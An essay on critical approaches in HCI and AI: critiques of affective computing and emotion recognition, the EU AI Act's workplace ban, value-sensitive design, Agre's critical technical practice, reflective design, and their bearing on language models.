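Affective computing researchers can reasonably reply that other researchers calibrate instruments this way all the time. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold before anyone would trust them, and today a parent believes the thermometer over a child who says he feels fine. Self-report does have the faults on the list. Affective computing researchers also don't have to claim direct access to feelings. Picard wrote that nobody can know exactly how another person feels and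 that everyone has to infer it. A machine's inference could be useful without being certain.

But people came to trust thermometers partly because different kinds agree with one another and with the freezing and boiling of water. Heart rate rises when a person climbs stairs as well as when they are angry. When it conflicts with what the person says they feel, a researcher needs some further reason to trust the heart rate instead. So the reply succeeds where several measures keep agreeing outside the laboratory, and researchers have to show this case by case.

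Anton Batliner and colleagues reported in 2003 that automatic telephone systems designed to detect frustration in callers' voices did well with actors in the laboratory but poorly with real callers. Boehner and her co-authors suggest that the actors had used the same stereotyped signs of frustration that the designers had built into the systems. An engineer could blame the training data and propose using recordings of real calls instead. That would probably help, but somebody would still have to listen to each recording and decide whether the caller was frustrated, which brings back the human interpretation that the sensor was supposed to replace.

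Affective computing also involves more than reading signals. Gratch (2021), in *The field of Affective Computing*, defines it as the study of "recognizing, understanding, simulating and stimulating affective states", which is broad enough to include systems like Affector. Psychology has not settled how to define emotion either. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* reports that researchers broadly agree that emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, but have many different ideas about how to define them beyond that.

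A critic can check what the 2007 argument says about the validation procedure, the telephone results, Miro's failure and the customs of Ifaluk. Its claims that emotion is made in interaction, and that measuring emotion helps to make it what it is, are interpretations of this material, as the authors acknowledge. They offer "not a refutation" but a choice between two models, and hold that neither is more correct in advance. This seems to conflict with their statement that the informational view "distorts" everyday emotional experience, since a view can distort an experience only if there is some fact about it to get wrong. Their advice on how to choose is more useful. They would ask who gets to decide what a person feels, and which emotional experiences a design leaves out.

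### Emotion recognition since language models

Those questions have become more practical as software has improved at the tasks the papers criticised. In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which involve reading about a situation and judging what someone probably feels or what response would be best. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people in the tests' original studies, so computers can now make such judgements. *How emotion is made and measured* had described it as unlikely that computer systems would ever fully understand emotions. Test scores don't settle that question, but they make the prediction less secure.

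The result also fits the interactional model in one respect. A language model has no access to anyone's pulse. It learned about anger from what people have written about it, including what provokes it and when it is justified. Dourish thought the informational model ignored this kind of cultural knowledge. However, the tests use short scenarios about invented people, with agreed answers. Judging what a real user feels at a given moment is a different task, and it is still hard to find anything to check that judgment against.

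Conversation with a chatbot blurs the two models further. A user who describes a bad day may discover what she feels as she types, much as the interactional model describes. If the chatbot replies that she sounds resentful, she may reject the word or start to feel resentful. Salah and El Ali (2025) include interfaces that elicit, enhance or influence emotions in their definition of affective user interfaces. The 2007 paper had described something similar with approval. In the "affective loop" of the Swedish researcher Kristina Höök and her colleagues, a user makes an expressive gesture, the system reinforces it, and the user tends to come to feel the emotion even if she was only pretending. This is harmless in a playful text-messaging program, but it is a reason for caution in a product whose maker profits from strong feelings. A designer of such a product who no longer asks whether the system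 is right about the user has one less way to notice the harm.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble gives a scientific reason for the ban, that expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations and even within one person, and a political one, that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be monitoring. Both resemble points in the 2007 paper, but psychologists, campaigners and others had made them too, so the resemblance is not evidence that the paper influenced the Act.

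The details show what the lawmakers considered most dangerous. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In guidelines issued the same month, the European Commission said that a call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but that the workplace ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The technology could be identical and equally inaccurate in both cases, but the employer has more power over its employees than over its customers. The guidelines also exclude inference from written text alone, so a chatbot that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages can fall outside the ban, even though language models read typed messages better than any other input.

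### Values beside usability

Dourish made a more general case in *Seeing like an interface* (2007), a conference paper that cites both Agre's 1997 chapter and *Reflective Design*. It begins with mobile computing, where researchers had often asked how to move desktop applications onto portable devices. Dourish pointed out that people also experience everyday places through the technology they carry. For instance, a phone map presents a city as a set of destinations and routes, and a person who always walks with one may come to see the city that way.

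Dourish extended his argument about emotion, which had concerned one assumption in one field, to computers in general. He thought computers had become "cultural objects in a radically different way" since HCI began. They had spread through daily life and into people's imagination, and he wanted HCI to study what they meant as well as how well they worked. In a passage that Nova (2008) quotes at length in *Paul Dourish on reflective HCI*, he asked that cultural assumptions and values play "as important a role as traditional usability metrics", both during design and in judging whether a design has succeeded.

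Nova, who was working with game designers on gestural controls for the Nintendo Wii, wondered how he could use reflective HCI in a room with level designers, a production manager and the lead coder. A usability test gives them a definite finding, such as that a player missed the same door fourteen times. Nova thought reflective HCI could at least raise questions that sometimes led a team to reconsider such results. That benefit is modest and believable, but Dourish had asked for equal weight, and a team with a deadline will find it much easier to move the door than to decide what the game assumes about its players.

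## Where the positions part, and what they have meant for AI development

A team that wanted to give values the same weight as usability, as Dourish asked, would first have to decide which values to consider. Batya Friedman's value-sensitive design offers a procedure for this, but Sengers and colleagues thought designers who relied on it could miss something.

### The values nobody argues about

Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, designers use moral philosophy to work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and where those values conflict. In the empirical part, they use social science methods to study how the affected people think and act in relation to those values. In the technical part, they trace how the system's features help or hinder particular values.

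Sengers and colleagues illustrate the method with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and can use to recognise her later. In 2002, Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten published a redesign of how Mozilla, an open-source web browser, handled them. The central value was informed consent, which Friedman and her colleagues divided into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. A browser that asks permission for every cookie obtains a kind of agreement but makes the web miserable to use, so the team aimed to distract people as little as possible. Their version let users notice cookies at the edge of their attention, and offered information and controls when a cookie arrived.

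Designers and users might argue about how prominent such a display should be and still share the unspoken assumption that online privacy is a matter of individuals making choices about cookies. Someone who questioned this assumption might ask why a website should be free to track people who fail to object. After years of cookie banners that many people click away unread, that looks like a better question than it probably did in 2002.

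Sengers and colleagues criticized participatory design over the problem of shared values, and this criticism applies only partly to Friedman's method. She draws on moral philosophy so that the values under discussion don't depend on what users happen to mention. Sengers and colleagues praised her for going beyond what stakeholders want and asking which values unconsciously shape a design. Yet in discussing their museum guides, they wrote that value-sensitive design would have required visitors or curators to ask for a different experience first. These two statements conflict, and the first describes the method better. A value-sensitive designer could have listed visitors as stakeholders, considered how the guide affected their autonomy, and noticed that only the curator got to speak, all without anyone requesting a change.

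A narrower version of the complaint still holds. Friedman's core values concern justice, well-being, welfare and rights, and a designer who checked an ordinary museum guide against them might well approve it, since giving accurate information to willing listeners doesn't obviously violate any of them. But looking for what a field has neglected also takes imagination or luck, and in the museum it depended on a comment channel that hardly anyone used.

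At a workshop in the same year, the Cornell group proposed Agre's approach as a complement to the ethics-based methods already in use (Boehner, David and colleagues, 2005, *Critical technical practice as a methodology for values in design*). They presented four case studies in which it helped identify hidden values and develop technical alternatives. It seems sensible to use ethics to protect values people already recognise and critical technical practice to find assumptions they have overlooked.

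Some people close to value-sensitive design later moved in the same direction. In 2012 Alan Borning, who had worked with Friedman on the method, and Michael Muller wrote that its proponents sometimes claimed too much. They wanted a more modest position on universal values, and they asked researchers to make their own voice clearer when reporting a study. The second request is close to the principle in "Reflective Design" that designers should examine their own part in the process.

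Researchers have since applied value-sensitive design to machine learning. In 2018, Haiyi Zhu and colleagues adapted it to build an algorithm that recruits editors to Wikipedia's volunteer projects. Two years later, C. Estelle Smith, Bowen Yu and colleagues used the adapted method to study ORES, a machine-learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits and supports many of the site's tools. They found five values that the stakeholder groups shared, including that the system should reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopaedia and that human judgement should remain the final authority. They also found tensions between the values. For instance, a tool that saves work by quickly rejecting doubtful edits may also discourage well-meaning newcomers.

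The Wikipedia study gives developers something definite to act on, which reflective design often doesn't. But its main finding is a set of values that all the groups share, and "Reflective Design" implies that shared values most need questioning. For instance, all the groups might accept that software can learn to rate the quality of an edit from existing editors' judgements. Someone whose knowledge comes from a mainly oral tradition could do badly by that standard, and she is less likely to be among the stakeholders researchers interview.

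A machine learning system that goes on learning may also change in ways that undo the values its designers built in. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel pointed this out in 2021 and proposed continuing the investigation through the system's whole life and redesigning it when necessary. Friedman's Mozilla team didn't face this difficulty, because it could expect its cookie display to work the same way a year later.

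### What the military took from Pengi

Agre rejected the idea that a critic must first write a better program, but he also thought critics should keep building. Critical researchers in HCI have also worried, for their own reasons, about criticism that builds nothing. *A Dark Pattern in Humanistic HCI* (2016), a blog post by a promoter of humanistic approaches, criticizes papers whose only message is that the author loves some critical theorist and everybody in HCI should use that theorist too. The blogger admits contributing to the pattern. Agre made a similar admission, recalling that he had surely caused ill will by pressing Heidegger on AI colleagues who did not want him. Colleagues can at least use a program without having read the same books as its builder.

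It also lets them adopt the technique without the criticism. Other researchers cited the 1987 paper on Pengi widely, and Agre thought one reason was that military strategy happened to be turning toward autonomous battlefield robots under the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon research programme. ARPA, the military's research agency, and the AI community soon reached a new consensus about the need for "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning". Agre and Chapman had little part in it. The new vocabulary described an alternative to planning as a kind of planning. Agre had started from kitchens and other familiar places where most things stay put, but researchers now wrote about agents in uncertain and unpredictable environments.

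Agre acknowledged that a foundation that existed to support military research had paid for his first five years of graduate school. Its fellows had to sit through luncheon speeches by Edward Teller, the hydrogen-bomb physicist, but it knowingly supported several students who opposed militarism. Money from the foundation, and later from ARPA, supported him through many months of reading phenomenology and literary theory alongside his technical work. He wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced his ideas before the military showed any interest in them, but wrote that he could not know.

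Rodney Brooks, and Stanley Rosenschein with Leslie Kaelbling, were arriving at similar designs and published related work in 1986, with what Agre considered less elaborate philosophy behind it. This is a problem for critical technical practice, because it suggests that engineers could reach much the same technique without the critique. It would also explain why people so easily adopted the technique without the critique. Still, few AI researchers would have encountered the critique if no program had come with it. Building a program seems to have made researchers pay attention to Agre without giving him any control over what they took from his work.

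Sengers's doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s drew on Agre and tied technique and criticism more tightly together. Researchers were building animated characters out of separate behaviours, and the more behaviours they added, the more the characters tended to jump between activities for no apparent reason. Sengers traced this to the field's habit of dividing an agent into parts and focusing on how each part worked internally, when viewers were trying to understand a whole character. Her system, the Expressivator, inserted short transitions that showed why a character was changing what it did. An engineer who borrowed the transitions would also have to accept some of the criticism, because they serve no purpose unless the viewer's interpretation matters. But the military also had less interest in more intelligible cartoon characters than in improvising robots.

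HCI has had to deal with success on a much larger scale. Dourish (2019), in *User experience as legitimacy trap*, recalled that for many years people looked puzzled when someone said they worked on user interface design. The terms became familiar as interactive devices spread. More recently, after scandals over profiling, tracking, targeted manipulation and digital addiction, the same remark was "likely to evoke a skeptical or mistrustful response". An addictive app can pass every usability test, and its ease of use may make it more addictive. The scandals suggest that many products were designed without giving values the weight Dourish had asked for in 2007.

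Dourish also questioned whether design was the right remedy. HCI treats design as its main way of changing the world, and *The Allure and the Paucity of Design* (Dourish, 2021) examines the limits of that position. Agre and the Cornell group both wanted criticism to lead to a new artifact. Building one is a good way to test whether an idea works, but it can also encourage researchers to answer a political problem with another product.

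*On Being Iterated* (Dourish, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) asked what designers demand of people when they keep returning with new versions. It drew on the four authors' experience with Aboriginal Australian communities and on feminist and decolonial thought, and it concentrated on the emotional side of taking part. A prototype that breaks down may give a researcher an instructive impasse, but for the community it may mean another round of visitors, more explaining, and still nothing that works. The paper cites neither Agre nor "Reflective Design", so it is not a reply to them. But its question applies to Agre, who wanted to learn from breakdowns, and to Sengers and colleagues, who wanted users to keep reflecting.

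Some AI researchers had begun asking whom such experiments might harm. In *Decolonial AI*, also from 2020, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac objected to companies that try out systems on people with little legal protection. One of their examples was the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which they described as beta-testing its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. They cited Agre and the HCI work that followed him, and proposed a critical technical practice of AI as the first of three tactics for a decolonial field. They wanted researchers to ask political questions during technical work instead of leaving them to a separate impact assessment. The paper names areas where practitioners could begin, such as fairness and safety, but it is a programme for research and does not present a system built this way.

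Two later papers on AI cite *On Being Iterated*. In 2023 Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed participatory AI projects and interviewed twelve researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on limited matters, such as the user interface, and seldom gave them power over the main decisions. In 2024 Harini Suresh and colleagues argued that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, which are intended for every possible use. They suggested giving communities a say over how a model is used in a particular domain, such as clinical care or journalism. Their paper offers a framework with case studies, and neither paper tested a new system. But Suresh's proposal gives developers a practical answer to the worry about iteration, since it asks people to help with decisions they have some chance of affecting.

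### Predictable behaviour and open meanings

Designers who ask people to reflect should be able to tell whether it helped. Sengers and colleagues admitted that they had no benchmark for this, and argued that every evaluation method affects the form of what it evaluates. For instance, to measure how quickly people finish a task, a designer has to build something that includes a task to finish. This is a good reason not to time museum visitors, but a weaker reason to accept having no standard at all, particularly if a bad design could lead to someone being refused a loan or misdiagnosed.

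A system can behave predictably while its meaning stays open, so interpretive flexibility need not make a medical device unreliable. The couples' circle responded to every click in the same way, and the couples decided what a click meant. Sengers and Bill Gaver similarly wrote in 2006 that designers could specify clearly how to use a system while leaving open what people would use it for and what it would mean to them. Hospital software could calculate a patient's risk score the same way each time and still leave the doctor free to decide that the score is misleading for this patient.

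Users have less freedom to interpret software as it does more on its own. If a program adjusts a drug dose automatically, the doctor may have no chance to interpret the change before the patient receives the dose. Leaving interpretation open can also benefit the maker more than the user. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice could shift the blame onto users, while sounding respectful, by saying that it always left them to decide what the output meant.

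Language models reverse the circle's arrangement, since a chatbot's answer may be clear and yet change the next time someone asks. More ambiguity would not help here. The principle in "Reflective Design" that technology should support scepticism about its own working seems more useful. A chatbot could, for example, show a user several answers to the same question when the answers differ. A designer could then test whether users catch more errors, which is a more definite measure than whether they reflected.

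Dourish has worked on a related problem, how to explain a machine-learning system's decision to the person it affects. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2023), he and seven other researchers, including Ronal Singh and Tim Miller, started from counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different to change the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been lower. A directive explanation adds something she could do about it, such as paying off a credit card. The researchers defined a general and a more specific form, described how to generate both by computer, and ran two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative, each covering both credit scoring and employee satisfaction.

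Participants significantly preferred both directive forms to the counterfactual without directions. Their preferences also depended on individual and social factors, and the researchers concluded that a system needs to know something about the recipient and the situation before it can choose an explanation, which fits Dourish's older view that designers can't settle meaning in advance. The preference for directions is harder to reconcile with interpretive flexibility, because many people apparently like to be told what to do.

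People's preferences are only part of what matters. A directive tells the applicant how to satisfy the bank's model as it stands. If the model penalises her for something irrelevant, good directions will help her adapt to a bad rule. Sengers and colleagues would presumably also want her to be able to question the rule, so a bank could explain how to challenge a decision as well as how to change it.

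The explanations paper is about decisions such as loans and is not evidence of a position on larger AI risks. As of July 2026, the publication list on Dourish's website had no title on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

Agre mentioned simulated neural networks among the techniques that early researchers took seriously, but his own examples were hand-coded programs. A critic could look for a mistaken idea about planning in the procedures a programmer had written. Developers of a learned system choose its training data, its objective and the tests it must pass, but most of its detailed procedures emerge from training. So a critic has to look for assumptions in those choices and in what developers count as success.

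Agre's point about vocabulary applies well to language models. Developers say that a model "reasons" when it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The term has a reasonably exact technical meaning, but some of its appeal comes from its association with human reasoning, as was true of "planning". Current models solve problems that would take a person a great deal of reasoning, so the word fits them better than it fit the programs Agre knew. Still, calling this reasoning doesn't establish that the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

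Agre's hope that researchers who got stuck would re-examine their ideas applies less well to language models. When a model fails, its developers can often add data or computing power until the failure goes away, without revising their ideas. Agre might have asked whether the problem was gone or only harder to see. The developers could answer that a method's continued success on new problems is also some evidence for the ideas behind it, and the progress of the past few years has made that answer much stronger than it was in 1997.
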